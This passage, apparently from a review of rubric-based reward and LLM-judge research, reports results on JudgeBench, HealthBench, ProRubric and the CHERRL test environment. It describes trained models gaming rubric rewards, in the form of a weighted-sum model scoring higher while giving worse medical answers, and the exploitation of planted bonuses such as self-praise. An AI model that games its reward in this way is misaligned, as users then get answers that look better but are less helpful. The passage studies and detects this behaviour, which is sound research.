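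The first draft of a rubric can matter more than its later refinement. *Rubrics on Trial* and *Rubric Armor* both had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write rubrics in one step and GPT-4.1-mini apply them to JudgeBench, the benchmark with objectively correct answers. Accuracy was 83.5 per cent in *Rubric Armor*, but no higher than 76 per cent on any of the benchmark's four parts in *Rubrics on Trial*. The prompts or model settings must account for the gap, which is larger than the four points that RubricArmor's refinement added.

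### Requiring criteria to hold together

Even with better criteria, a weighted sum can let easy points make up for a serious failure. ProRubric, the grouping method from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changes how the score combines the criteria. The table gives the results of the training experiment for Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, and appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use.

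| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered 38 per cent of the lost appropriateness and improved coverage. The model trained on the weighted sum answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, while the ProRubric model met both in 5,300 characters.

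Shortening answers by 42 per cent recovered almost none of the loss, so length was not its main cause. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40 per cent, about as much as ProRubric did.

Fine-tuning on good example answers, where they exist, may be a simpler remedy. A model trained this way, without reinforcement learning, had higher appropriateness than the untrained model. It also scored 35.1 on HealthBench, against 34.7 for ProRubric, but its score on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's hardly fell.

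The same paper shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Two judge models, neither shown a rubric, compared answers from the untrained model with answers from models trained on the weighted sum. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model 66 per cent of the time and the other 94 per cent. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model 1 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent.

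### Planting a known fault

Wang and colleagues, whose bonus for self-praise left a medical model worse than before training, built their test environment, CHERRL, partly to avoid this problem. CHERRL records the planted bonus separately from the ordinary judge's score. If the total rises while the ordinary score stalls or falls, the researchers know the model is exploiting the bonus.

The start of over-optimisation is less certain. Wang and colleagues place it at the first step where the gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted feature both pass set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The table gives the results for instruction-following tasks. Its last column compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps.

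| Planted bonus | Start (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| A certain format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

A trial run of 100 steps would have missed all three. The ordinary judge has its own biases, so its score is not true utility either, but researchers know what the planted fault is and can use it to test detection methods.

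Criterion dropout would not remove the bonus planted in CHERRL, because that bonus does not belong to any criterion. It also would not correct a verifier that is too generous to confident prose on every criterion.

### Ranking without training, and checks by people

A client who only wants to rank eight finished reports can use the methods that produce a better rubric in advance. RubricArmor and *Rubrics on Trial* both improved pairwise accuracy without training the model that writes the answers. Zhang and colleagues' refinement improved accuracy among strong answers, where it matters most for best-of-N selection. The client could also improve on that procedure by choosing the better of the top two reports instead of relying on GPT-4.1's guess. Grouping criteria, as ProRubric does, can also change a ranking, though most of the evidence for ProRubric comes from training.

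Dropout helps only in training, because averaging the reports' scores over many random subsets of the criteria would produce much the same ranking as the full rubric. Online elicitation also works during training, but the criteria it finds could be reused to rank outputs.

In all these studies, language models judged the quality of the trained models' written answers. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but models applied them. In the CHERRL study, five authors who did not know the estimated dates for the start of over-optimisation checked whether the planted features were visible around that time. This tested the dates, not the quality of the answers. The accuracy gains on JudgeBench have firmer support because its labels are based on objective correctness, but the gains do not show that a rubric ranks outputs as a particular stakeholder would.
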